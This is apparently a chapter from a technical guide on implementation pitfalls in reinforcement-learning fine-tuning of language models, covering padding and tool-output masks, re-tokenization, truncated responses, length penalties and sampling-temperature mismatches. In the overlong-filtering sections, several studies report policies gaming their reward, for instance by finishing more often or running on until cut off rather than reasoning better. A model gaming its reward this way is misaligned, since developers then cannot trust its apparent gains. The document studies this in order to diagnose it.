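If the reward is read from the wrong token, training continues without an error, and the reward may even rise while the summaries don't improve. One test is to assert that the token at the chosen index is EOS in every finished response. Another is to score the held-out human comparisons with the reinforcement-learning stage's code and check that accuracy matches the figure from reward-model training, which averaged 69% for Huang and colleagues' largest model.

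### How padding leaks into the statistics

Once the rewards are right, padding can still distort everything the program calculates from them. Suppose the four response tokens in row A have advantages of 1.4, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, the two in row B have −0.2 and −0.4, and row B's two padding positions hold zeros. Many PPO programs whiten the advantages, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The whitening function in OpenAI's 2019 code averages over the whole array. That was fine there, because every response had the same number of tokens, but here it gives the wrong result:

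| | With the mask | Without the mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Standard deviation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Whitened advantage of row A's comma | 1.41 | 1.72 |
| Whitened advantage of row A's EOS token | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| Whitened advantage of each padding token | excluded | −0.63 |

The missing mask reverses the sign of the advantage for row A's EOS token, so the update makes the token slightly more likely instead of less likely. The padding tokens now have advantages too. If the loss also lacks a mask, the program trains the policy on these tokens and counts them in the loss's denominator.

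Padding can distort KL sums by a larger factor. If the log-probability differences at row B's two real tokens are 0.10 and −0.02, the sum is 0.08. The policy and the reference model also assign log-probabilities at the two padding positions, and if these differ by 0.5 at each, the sum becomes 1.08. The penalty would then depend mostly on how much padding the response has. In Huang and colleagues' 53-token window, a 32-token summary leaves about 40% of the positions as padding.

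In generalized advantage estimation, the error travels backward from the padding into the response. Suppose the reward at the EOS token is 0.65 and the value model predicted 0.5 before it. With $\gamma = 1$, the correct advantage is 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15. Huang and colleagues start the value model as a copy of the reward model, so its untrained outputs could well be around −4 at padding positions. If the code doesn't set those to zero, the prediction error at the EOS token becomes

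$$\delta = 0.65 + (-4) - 0.5 = -3.85$$

At the last padding column, the prediction jumps from −4 to zero, which adds an error of +4. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and two padding tokens, the advantage at the EOS token is −3.85 + 0.95² × 4 = −0.24. With 21 padding tokens, it is −2.49. The update would discourage the policy from stopping, even though stopping earned more than expected. At $\lambda = 1$ the two errors cancel exactly and the advantage is 0.15 again, so this bug can go unnoticed until someone lowers $\lambda$.

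Verma describes a bug in verl, a popular library for reinforcement learning on language models. When an episode never produced an EOS token, the library's response mask marked the padding up to the maximum length as valid. This contaminated the KL sum, the advantages, their normalization and the loss. Verma considers it the most dangerous of the library faults he lists, because it can last a whole run without an error message. His fix is to also exclude every token with the padding token's ID. This requires a padding token distinct from EOS, since otherwise the mask would also remove the EOS tokens.

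A developer can test for all these leaks at once by saving a batch, adding ten columns of padding, and recomputing the loss, the KL sum and the advantages of the real tokens. None should change beyond rounding. To make even a small leak obvious, the developer can also write a large value such as one million into every padded position of the rewards, values and log-probabilities. A finite number is better than NaN ("not a number"), which stays NaN when multiplied by a mask of zero and would raise false alarms.

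### Tool outputs and chat templates

By 2025, many developers were training agents, language models that call tools such as a search engine or a command line while working on a task. Each tool's output goes into the sequence, and the model continues from there. The response therefore contains real text tokens that the policy did not choose. Most of this work uses verifiable rewards, such as whether the final answer matches a reference or a program passes its tests.

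The usual solution is a second mask. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, multiplies the padding mask by a tool mask that is 0 on every tool output. The outputs stay in the attention mask because the model needs them as context, but the tool mask excludes them from the probability ratio and the loss.

*Search-R1* (2025) trained three- and seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models as search agents with and without this mask. The mask made training more stable and improved the results. *ZeroSearch* (2025) found the same with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, whose average score over seven question-answering benchmarks was 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without. Both projects scored the model's answers against reference answers. The 1.5-point gap is small next to the five-point spread between seeds that Verma measured on other tasks, so the agreement between the two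 projects is more convincing than either result alone.

Verma argues that training a model to predict tool outputs is harmful because the model learns to invent them instead of calling the tool. He lists falling scores on held-out tasks and recitation of retrieved text as signs of this. The problem doesn't show up in the training loss, which keeps falling.

Two 2026 papers suggest exceptions to the rule that agents should never learn from tool outputs. *ECHO* adds a separate loss for predicting what the terminal will print and found that weights between 0.01 and 0.05 helped. At 0.1, the policy stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2, runs could collapse into useless actions whose outputs were easy to predict. *Don't Mask the Environment* studies fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It found that training only on the agent's actions left the model worse than the base model at predicting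 terminal output, and suggests this may partly explain the model's weaker results after reinforcement learning.

These findings are consistent with masking tool outputs in the policy loss. Without that mask, the update makes a tool's output more likely when the task succeeds and less likely when it fails, which makes little sense for text the policy didn't write. ECHO's extra loss rewards accurate prediction whether or not the task succeeds, and the developer sets its weight separately. But the case for masking tool outputs during supervised fine-tuning is weaker than the usual advice implies.

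The mask can fail if the chat template doesn't support it. A chat template is a small program that turns a list of messages into one string, with labels showing who wrote each message. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, can use markers in the template to find the model's own messages. Verma reports that the template for Qwen3.5 lacks these markers, so the option that restricts fine-tuning to the model's messages either stops with an error or returns a mask of all zeros. If the mask is all zeros, training continues but the model learns nothing. Verma suggests asserting that the mask is as long as the token array, that its sum is above zero and that it is 0 on every tool output, then decoding one example to check which parts count.

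Training and evaluation can also accidentally use different templates. According to Verma's catalog, the reward then rises while evaluation scores fall, and many responses are badly formatted in evaluation but none are in training. Recording a hash (a short fingerprint) of the formatted prompt in both places would reveal the difference.

### When text does not return to the same tokens

Agent programs often store a conversation as text and convert it back to tokens for training. This can change the tokens, because different token sequences can decode to the same string. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "Hello" as "Hel" and "lo". Converting the text back gives a single token for the whole word, so the trainer updates the probability of a token the policy never sampled.

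The text itself can also change. If the program parses a tool call and writes it out again, it may insert spaces after commas and colons. Some templates for reasoning models delete earlier reasoning whenever a new user message arrives, and some agent programs trigger this by sending terminal output as user messages. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post by Microsoft Research's Agent Lightning team on the blog of the generation program vLLM, adds that a parser may silently repair a malformed tool call, which hides the model's mistake from training.

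Checking that every probability ratio equals 1 on the first minibatch can miss this fault. If the trainer computes both the old and the new probabilities on the re-encoded tokens, the ratio is 1 even though the tokens are wrong. A direct test is to check that the token IDs reaching the trainer are identical to those the generation software recorded.

The remedy is to keep the sampled tokens. vLLM can now return token IDs along with the text, and *Polar* (2026) and *ProRL Agent* (2026) both carry these IDs from generation to training. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) reduces the method to one rule, which is never to re-encode decoded tokens. The program keeps a growing list of tokens, decodes a copy to check whether the model called a tool, and appends only the tokens of the tool's reply. It extends the loss mask at the same time, while the source of each token is still known.

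The rule requires a template that leaves the earlier text unchanged when a tool's reply is added. A 12-line test in *Agentic RL* formats a dummy conversation with and without the reply and checks that the longer version begins with the shorter one. Of 19 model families, only Qwen3 failed, because its template puts an empty reasoning block only in the model's latest message, so the block disappears once a reply follows. Changing one line of the template fixes this.

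The tokens where two messages meet can still be wrong even if that test passes. Qwen3 stops generating at its end-of-message token, but its template adds a newline after it. LMSYS's training software, Miles, inserts that newline before the next message. After each rollout, it also compares the stored tokens with those produced by formatting the conversation again. The markers between messages must match exactly, but the text between the markers only has to decode to the same string, so harmless differences in how the text is split into tokens aren't flagged.

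Keeping the model's original tokens can introduce an error if the agent program has already re-encoded the history. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) points out that restoring them changes the prompt under which the trainer evaluates the next response. The trainer needs the tokens that the model received at each step, even if they differ from those it wrote earlier. When an agent replaces its history with a summary, *Agentic RL* recommends treating everything up to the last replacement as a prompt, with a loss mask of zero. This is correct but can exclude most of a long rollout from the loss.

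The damage from re-encoding depends on whether the text changes. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, studied the case where it stays the same, using verifiable rewards on arithmetic problems. In a small Qwen model, they split about one token in 25 into two pieces. This moved the update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch of eight responses with a different one. Splitting the earliest possible token in each response moved the update 1.65 times as far as splitting the latest.

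Ordinary re-encoding changes far fewer tokens. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded responses from four models, up to 5.2% of responses changed, but never more than 0.08% of tokens. They also trained 18 pairs of models on a fixed set of responses to school mathematics problems, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model trained on the original tokens was more accurate in 14 pairs. The average difference was 1.6 percentage points in its favor, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the loss of accuracy was too small to measure reliably even at more than a hundred times the natural rate of token changes.

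Changes to the text may be the greater risk. In cases that Dong and Qin constructed, reapplying a chat template preserved the text in only two of six conversations, and converting a parsed tool call back to text preserved the original in none of nine. They did not measure how such changes affect a training update.

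## Ending the response: length limits and truncated samples

A language model can generate tokens indefinitely, so the program has to impose a maximum length. The limit also reduces training time, because many programs wait for the longest response in a batch before they update the policy. *UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a batch in which 80% of the responses end within 64,000 tokens, but the update has to wait for one that runs to 128,000.

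A response is truncated if it reaches the length limit before the model produces an EOS token. The training program can score the truncated text as it stands, assign it a fixed low reward, leave it out of the loss (overlong filtering), or subtract a penalty that grows as a response nears the limit.

Scoring a truncated response without changing it works badly if the reward model was trained only on scores at the EOS token, because the response has no EOS token where the score can be read.

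A checker usually marks a truncated response wrong because it contains no final answer. But *Part I* describes weaker models that reach the correct answer and then keep writing aimlessly until the limit. The checker finds the answer and returns 1, so training encourages responses that run on until they are cut off.

### Fixed penalties in OpenAI's early systems

OpenAI's 2019 system wrote 24-token continuations of a text. Ziegler and colleagues cut each continuation at the first period between tokens 16 and 24, and gave any continuation without one a reward of −1. They described this as a crude approximation to the end of a sentence, which made the human raters' task somewhat easier. Hugging Face's 2023 post describes how the code applies this rule. The program samples all 24 tokens, replaces everything after the first period from token 16 onward with padding, and runs the reward model on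 the result. If there is no such period, it overwrites the score with −1.

The rule in OpenAI's later summarization system is less certain. Huang and colleagues noticed that the released model's summaries were always shorter than 48 tokens and always ended with an EOS token. They proposed a three-step explanation: the sampler draws 48 tokens regardless of any EOS token, the program replaces everything after the first EOS token with padding, and a summary with no EOS token gets a score of −1. They cite code for the first two steps but only "suspect" the third, by analogy with the 2019 system. We can't infer the exact score from the summaries, since any sufficiently low reward would teach a model to stop.

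The sampling step is also in dispute. The 2023 post cites a different line of the summarization code and says that sampling stops at the EOS token. The reward model receives the same text either way, but sampling past EOS wastes computation and adds tokens that the masks have to exclude.

The effect of a −1 penalty depends on the scale of the other scores. The 2019 code rescaled the reward model so that the starting model's responses had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which put the penalty one standard deviation below the mean. Huang and colleagues shifted their scores but did not rescale them. For one Reddit post, their largest reward model gave the human-written summary −1.66 and a fine-tuned model's finished summary −3.42. Both scores are below −1, so a policy that wrote summaries like these would have earned more on that post by never stopping. After reinforcement learning,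 a policy's summary of the same post scored 2.87, so by then −1 was a real penalty. Their policies did learn to stop, but a developer who copies the −1 penalty should check that most finished responses score above it at the start of training.

### How each rule changes the update

Under GRPO, the treatment of truncated responses also affects the finished ones, because all of them share a group average. Suppose a policy writes four responses to a mathematics problem. One finishes with the correct answer, one finishes with a wrong answer, and two are truncated. A checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The advantages are:

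| Rule for truncated responses | Correct | Wrong | Each truncated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as wrong | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Give them a reward of −1 | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| Leave them out of the loss but not the group average | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Leave them out of both | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

With a reward of −1 for truncation, the wrong answer has a positive advantage, and the update makes it more likely. This is reasonable if the truncated responses were endless repetition, but if they were sound attempts at a hard problem, the policy learns to guess early.

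The last two rows both use overlong filtering, but they differ in how strongly they push the policy to finish. When truncated responses stay in the group average, the two finished responses have a total advantage of 1.15, so training still favors finishing overall. When truncated responses are also removed from the average, the finished responses' advantages sum to zero and that push disappears. The phrase "masked truncated samples" in a paper may refer to either method.

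### DAPO's gradual penalty

A fixed penalty treats a response one token under the limit quite differently from one that reaches it. *DAPO* (2025), a modified version of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, adds a penalty that rises gradually:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0, & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1, & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

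Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $L_{\max}$ is the limit and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is the width of the penalty zone. With a limit of 20,480 tokens and a zone of 4,096, the penalty starts at 16,384. A response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the zone and loses

$$\frac{16{,}384 - 18{,}432}{4{,}096} = -0.5$$

The paper calls 16,384 the "expected maximum length", so a programmer could easily mistake it for $L_{\max}$ and start the penalty at 12,288.

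DAPO's checker gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. After the length penalty, a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5, and a wrong one of the same length earns −1.5. A correct answer that ends exactly at the limit earns 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. With a checker that returns 1 and 0, both would earn 0, so the penalty formula needs adjusting when the reward scale changes.

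GRPO can also make the gradual length penalty abrupt, because it magnifies small differences in reward. If all four responses in a group are correct and one of them runs 410 tokens into the zone, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9. The long response then has an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it were the only wrong answer in the group. The full DAPO system avoids this case because it discards prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong.

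### DAPO's ladder of results

DAPO began as an attempt to match a DeepSeek result. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning and reached 47% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems with integer answers. The DAPO team's first GRPO run on the same model reached only 30%, and they suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details. They then added changes one after another and recorded the score each time, averaged over 32 attempts at the test:

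| System | AIME 2024 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | +6 |
| + higher upper clipping limit (0.28 instead of 0.2) | 38 | +2 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 | +3 |
| + token mean in place of sequence mean | 42 | +1 |
| + replacing prompts with all-correct or all-wrong responses | 50 | +8 |
| DeepSeek's result | 47 | |

The two changes to the treatment of long responses account for nine of the 20 points. The final system needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's.

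Each number in the last column is the effect of adding a component to those already above it, not the component's effect on its own. The token mean added only one point here, but it might have added five to plain GRPO, because the earlier changes may have already fixed the same problem. Replacing uninformative prompts might have added little without the changes before it. Five components that can each be on or off have 32 combinations, and the table covers six. Adding the components in a different order could change their individual effects, even with the same first and last scores.

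The effect of the gradual penalty depends on whether overlong filtering stays on. If it does, truncated responses are excluded from the loss, so the penalty mostly affects responses that finish inside the penalty zone. If the penalty replaces filtering, truncated responses return to the loss with a reward of −2. DAPO's table presents the penalty as an addition to filtering, but the paper's training objective has no mask for truncated responses, and the paper describes the penalty as a way to shape their reward.

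Some of the steps are also small relative to the noise. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a report on Nvidia's seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, finds that an AIME 2024 score averaged over 32 attempts has a standard deviation of 1.2 points from sampling alone. If DAPO's scores are about as noisy, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The steps of one and two points then can't be distinguished from chance, even before allowing for variation between training runs. The gains of six and eight points are too large to be sampling noise, but the effect of the training seed is unknown because each version was run only once.

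### When overlong filtering helps

*Part I*, from Alibaba and several universities, tested filtering on its own. The researchers trained 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, using both the base version and an aligned version that had already had further training. They used PPO's clipped loss without a value model or a KL penalty, and sampled eight responses to each of 128 prompts per batch. The training problems came in easy, medium and hard sets of 5,000 each. The reward came from checking the model's answer, and the researchers measured the results by accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. They removed many problems whose answer was "True" or "False", because a model can get those right with faulty reasoning.

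The filtering experiment used the eight-billion-parameter models, trained under different length limits. Filtering brought substantial gains with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but most of the benefit disappeared at 20,000, probably because the two limits cut off different kinds of response. At 20,000 tokens, the truncated responses were more often repetitive text that would never have ended, and penalizing that does no harm. At 8,000, more of them were cut off in the middle of productive reasoning. The evidence consists of learning curves, and the published configuration lists a single seed. The shaded bands around the curves show how much accuracy fluctuated during training, not how much it varied between runs.

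In the same experiment, filtering reduced the share of truncated responses that were stuck in repetition. The authors take this as a sign that the model had become better at stopping at the right point. But filtering also removes the penalty for running long, so the share could also have fallen because more non-repetitive responses reached the limit.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* found the same dependence on the limit. Its authors trained on mathematics with checked answers in four stages, raising the limit from 8K to 16K, 24K and 32K tokens, and ran each stage with and without filtering from the same starting point. At 8K, where about 30% of responses were initially too long, filtering gave a notable benefit. The benefit was smaller at 16K and absent at 24K. At 32K, the model did better without filtering, and it kept its lead when the authors raised the limit to 64K for testing:

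| Test | 32K, filtered | 32K, unfiltered | 64K, filtered | 64K, unfiltered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

According to the paper, training without filtering taught the model to be more concise. The mathematics scores fit this explanation, since the gap shrinks to 0.6 and 0.3 points once the filtered model has room to finish. The gap on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, stays about the same, so something besides running out of space must contribute to it. All four rows compare the same two training runs, and the gaps on mathematics are about the size of the sampling noise.

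### When it removes the pressure to stop

The clearest negative result comes from the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025). Its authors trained a seven-billion-parameter model on checked answers with an 8K limit, which initially truncated about 40% of responses. They start from a simple identity. If a truncated response always earns 0, the average reward for a prompt is

$$p_{\text{finish}} \times \text{accuracy}_{\text{finished}}$$

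where $p_{\text{finish}}$ is the probability that a response ends within the limit. A policy can increase its reward by reasoning better or just by finishing more often. In an unfiltered run, the policy began with the latter. Over the first 100 steps, the truncated share dropped sharply and overall accuracy rose, while accuracy among finished responses fell. That fall doesn't have to mean worse reasoning, because the newly finished responses may have been attempts at harder problems.

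Both kinds of filtering were meant to direct training toward accuracy. Removing truncated responses from both the group average and the loss raised accuracy among finished responses, as intended. But the truncated share also kept rising, and overall training accuracy fell. The paper describes this as a form of reward hacking, in which the policy exploits a flaw in the reward. Removing truncated responses only from the loss gave results between these and those without filtering, as the arithmetic of the group advantages would suggest.

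All three versions had the same accuracy on AIME 2024 when the limit was raised to 32K for testing. The unfiltered model reached it with much shorter responses, and its accuracy and response length both increased when training continued under a longer limit. The final system therefore doesn't use filtering.

This conflicts with *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, which found a benefit at the same 8K limit. The two projects used different starting models and data. They may also have filtered differently, since *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* describes masking the whole sample without assigning a reward but does not give the formula for the group average.

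Filtering can also leave too little to learn from. Verma describes a run in which many good responses reached the length limit. Filtering discarded most of the batch, the remaining responses in each group seldom differed in reward, and learning stalled with no sign of the cause in the loss. If 70% of responses are truncated independently of one another, about a quarter of groups of eight will contain at most one finished response. Verma responded by raising the limit.

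Masking truncated responses more selectively may avoid some of these problems. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), which trains coding models, reports that masking every truncated response made performance rise quickly and then decline, while responses lost variety faster. Masking only 30% of them made responses lengthen almost as fast as masking all of them. Training was more stable and final performance was better with a conditional mask, which excludes a truncated response from the loss only if its answer is not incorrect and it does not repeat itself. Repetitive responses stay in the loss, so the policy still learns to avoid them.

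### Finishing more often without reasoning better

If a policy can gain reward just by finishing, an increase in accuracy under a tight limit is ambiguous. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how much finishing alone can raise accuracy. They trained four models with GRPO on mathematics problems under a 4K-token limit, using rewards that did not depend on whether the answer was right. One reward was the negative of the response's length divided by the limit. The other was the negative sum of the entropy at each token, which measures the model's uncertainty about what to write next, so it discouraged both length and uncertainty.

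Accuracy rose anyway. With the length reward, Qwen3-8B went from 1.25% to 42.9% on AIME 2024, while the truncated share fell from 98.3% to 47.1%. Eight attempts at each of 30 problems make 240 responses, so these percentages can be turned back into counts:

| | Start | Peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished responses | 4 of 240 | 127 of 240 |
| Correct responses | 3 | 103 |
| Accuracy among finished responses | 75% | 81% |

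Nearly all of the improvement came from the model finishing its responses. It could already solve many such problems, and scored 63.3% on the 2026 edition of the test with a 32K limit.

Under the 4K limit, the length reward raised Qwen3-8B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 41.0% to 63.1%, while ordinary GRPO with checked answers raised it to 62.6%. GRPO with checked answers did better on a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, scoring 47.4% against 44.7% for the length reward. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen using labeled AIME answers, so a developer without such answers would not have known when to stop training.

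Stopping at the right time matters because the gains did not last. In a separate run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 16K limit, the length reward first shortened responses without affecting accuracy, then destroyed the policy:

| Training step | Average length in tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11,310 | 25.3% |
| 65 | 8,015 | 25.5% |
| 85 | 4,195 | 18.0% |
| 90 | 954 | 8.3% |
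| 125 | 0 | 0% |

An empty response is the best possible one under this reward. Models with stronger baseline mathematics generally held out longer before collapsing.

The rise and collapse also occurred in a control experiment that used a token mean instead of the sequence mean, so the extra weight that a sequence mean gives to tokens in short responses can't be the whole explanation. In a second control, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the rewards among responses, which removed the link between a response's reward and its length. Surprisingly, accuracy still rose for a while, so something in the training setup other than the length reward may have contributed to the early gains.

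The same ambiguity affects ordinary training with checked answers. *PAEC* (2026) used a limit of 3,072 tokens, which truncated about a tenth of responses at first and fewer later, and acknowledges that the limit may select against long responses. A developer can separate gains from fewer truncations from gains in accuracy by logging the truncated share and the accuracy of finished responses alongside the reward, and by testing with a limit that few responses reach.

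### Rewards that push responses past the limit

Other parts of the reward can work against the rule for truncation. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), which trains models on mathematics without reference answers, describes a length reward that made responses grow too quickly. By step 54, 52.9% of responses were truncated, and performance fell severely. The paper instead uses a reward that starts to penalize length before the limit.

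Agents have a similar problem with tool calls. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model with access to a code interpreter stopped writing code when the reward depended only on the outcome, because its early programs kept failing. A bonus for each tool call fixed that, but the model then made so many calls that it ran out of context before it could submit an answer, and accuracy dropped. The paper's method keeps the bonus at the start of training and gradually reduces it.

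### Continuing unfinished responses later

Some truncation is avoidable because a program does not have to finish every response before each update. Du and colleagues divide a 128K limit into eight segments of 16K. Responses that finish within a segment go into training. The program saves the others, continues them in the next step, and truncates only those that reach 128K. In a test with a 64K limit, dividing generation into four segments cut the time per step from 1,240 to 601 seconds.

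Several versions of the policy may then have generated one response, which complicates the probability ratio. Du and colleagues compared two solutions, with rewards from a model that checks final answers against a reference. The first divides by each segment's probabilities under the version that generated it. The second treats the whole response as if the current policy had generated it, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The second reflects the actual sampling less accurately, but it gave better results at 4K, 32K and 64K, and at 4K its curves nearly matched those of training without segments.

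## Sampling temperature, dropout and the policy's log-probabilities

The denominator of PPO's probability ratio is a token's probability under the policy that generated it. This probability depends on the sampling settings as well as the weights, so the log-probabilities in the update should come from the distribution that the program sampled from.

### Temperature

A language model's last layer outputs one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), slightly simplified:

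$$\pi(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $\tau$ is the temperature. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly.

For a vocabulary of two tokens with logits 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119 at temperature 1, and 0.946 and 0.054 at temperature 0.7. If the program samples at 0.7 but the trainer computes the new probabilities at 1, the ratio for the rarer token is 0.119/0.054, or about 2.2, even though the weights have not changed.

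With PPO's clipping, this error means the policy can learn to avoid rare tokens but not to use them more. A ratio of 2.2 is already past the usual upper limit of 1.2, so if the rare token has a positive advantage, the objective is flat and the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, that limit doesn't apply, and the gradient lowering the token's probability is 2.2 times as large as it should be.

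### Two ways to leave out the temperature

The old log-probabilities can come from the generation software or from a separate pass through the trainer, and the new ones always come from the trainer. Either set may lack the temperature. With sampling at 0.7, the two-token example gives these ratios before the first update:

| Old log-probability | New log-probability | Common token | Rare token | Average over sampled tokens |
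| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| scaled | scaled | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| scaled | unscaled | 0.93 | 2.19 | 1.00 |
| unscaled | scaled | 1.07 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| unscaled | unscaled | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The usual check, that every ratio equals 1 on the first minibatch, catches the fault when only one set of log-probabilities is scaled, but the developer has to look at individual ratios. When the old log-probabilities are scaled and the new ones aren't, a dashboard that shows only the mean won't show the fault. The average ratio is still 1, because the common token's small shortfall exactly offsets the rare token's large excess.

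If neither side is scaled, even the individual ratios are 1 and the check misses the error, but the update is still wrong. When the policy samples a token, the gradient raises that token's logit by one minus its probability and lowers every other logit by that token's probability, all multiplied by the advantage. If all tokens have the same advantage, these changes cancel on average when the sampling and gradient distributions match. With sampling at temperature 0.7 and gradients at 1, the common token's logit instead rises by an average of 0.946 − 0.881 = 0.065 per unit of advantage. A batch with a positive average advantage then makes the policy more certain, and one with a negative average makes it less certain, regardless of which tokens were good. GRPO's advantages sum to zero over the responses in a group, but if the loss weights every token equally, long responses count for more and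 the average over tokens may not be zero.

The KL penalty is also wrong. Suppose training raises the first logit from 2 to 3 while the reference model's stays at 2. The KL divergence between the two models is 0.031 at temperature 1 and 0.023 at 0.7. A program that samples at 0.7 but calculates the penalty from unscaled log-probabilities gets an average estimate of 0.065, more than twice either figure.

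OpenAI's 2019 code divides the logits by the sampling temperature before it computes log-probabilities. Without this step, at any temperature other than 1, the log-probabilities come from a different distribution than the samples. That mismatch may explain what happened when the Hugging Face team left out the division in 2023. In what the team's post calls an informal test with a learned reward, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse. The test is weak evidence because the post gives no curves, scores or number of seeds. The case for the division rests on the arithmetic, and it takes one line of code.

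A developer can catch the hidden fault by sampling the next token 1,000 times from one fixed prompt and comparing the counts with the trainer's probabilities. In the two-token example, the rare token would appear about 54 times, give or take 7, whereas the probabilities from a trainer that ignores the temperature would imply 119. This test also works for programs that make a single update per batch and reuse the new log-probabilities as the old ones, where the ratio is always 1 and so can't reveal the fault.

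### What the generation software returns

Whether the generation software's log-probabilities include the temperature depends on the program, its version and its settings. According to vLLM's current documentation, the V1 engine by default returns log-probabilities computed from the model's raw output, before temperature or any other adjustment. The option `processed_logprobs` returns them after temperature, top-k and top-p. A code change made this option return the final values because reinforcement learning may need them, so an older version may return something else under the same name.

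At temperature 1 with no other adjustments, the raw and processed log-probabilities are the same. A program can therefore run correctly until someone lowers the temperature, and then break.

*vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) describes how vLLM's default of returning raw log-probabilities affected PipelineRL, a training library that takes its old log-probabilities from vLLM. After an upgrade from vLLM 0.8.5 to 0.18.1, the reward and the trainer's log-probabilities soon departed from those of the earlier version. Switching to `processed_logprobs` brought the average ratio back to almost exactly 1. The share of clipped tokens, the KL divergence and the entropy still differed, because the upgrade had also changed caching and scheduling defaults, and because vLLM and the trainer computed the final layer at different numerical precision. The fall in reward therefore can't be attributed to the raw log-probabilities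 alone. The developers fixed these faults before adding any correction to the loss, since a correction could have hidden them.

### Top-k and top-p sampling

Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, so, like temperature, they change the sampling distribution.

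If four tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, a sampler with a top-p of 0.9 drops the last one and draws the others with probabilities of 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158. For each of these three, a trainer that uses the full softmax gets a ratio of 0.95 between its own probability and the sampler's.

Dividing by the correct old probability can't fix this completely. *Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that the sampler gives the dropped token a probability of zero, so the batch contains no example of it to reweight. The update still changes the token's probability, because each sampled token with a positive advantage lowers the dropped token's logit and each one with a negative advantage raises it. Probability can therefore drift toward tokens that the sampler keeps excluding, and no reward will correct the drift.

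*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) reports how far this can go with verifiable rewards. In 300-step runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average entropy over the last 20 steps was:

| Sampling | Trainer's softmax | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| top-p 0.95, top-k 512 | all tokens | 3.63 |
| top-p 1.0 | all tokens | 0.69 |
| top-p 0.95, top-k 512 | kept tokens only | 0.54 |

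In the usual natural-log units, an entropy of 3.63 corresponds to an even choice among 38 tokens, and 0.69 to an even choice between two. Each figure comes from one run, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to the random seed. The first run already used probability ratios against the truncated distribution. In a separate measurement, ratios left 98% of the drift in place after one update and made it seven times larger over four updates.

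The same paper surveyed 19 trainers, three generation programs, and 123 technical reports and public recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclose their sampling settings, seven had an uncorrected mismatch during training. Such a mismatch is often unintentional, because a training program can inherit settings from the file of recommended sampling settings that comes with many models, or fall back on its own defaults. The survey's example is ROLL, a training library that samples with a temperature of 0.95, a top-p of 0.7 and a top-k of 50 but does not divide the logits by the temperature in the trainer.

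*Part I* ran its experiments on ROLL with a temperature of 0.99, a top-p of 0.99 and a top-k of 100. It used these settings for all the methods it compared, and they are so close to plain sampling that any per-token mismatch was probably small.

The simplest remedy is not to truncate. OpenAI's 2019 code sampled from the whole vocabulary, and *Stale but Stable* did the same, with a temperature of 1. The average KL divergence between its trainer and its generation software stayed around 0.001.

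A developer who wants truncation can save the set of kept tokens at every position and have the trainer set all other logits to minus infinity before the softmax. *Stale but Stable* credits this method to a model called MAI-Thinking-1 but does not compare it with turning truncation off. Recomputing the set in the trainer is unsafe because, after an update, the policy's top-p set may no longer contain the sampled token, whose log-probability would then be minus infinity.

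### Dropout

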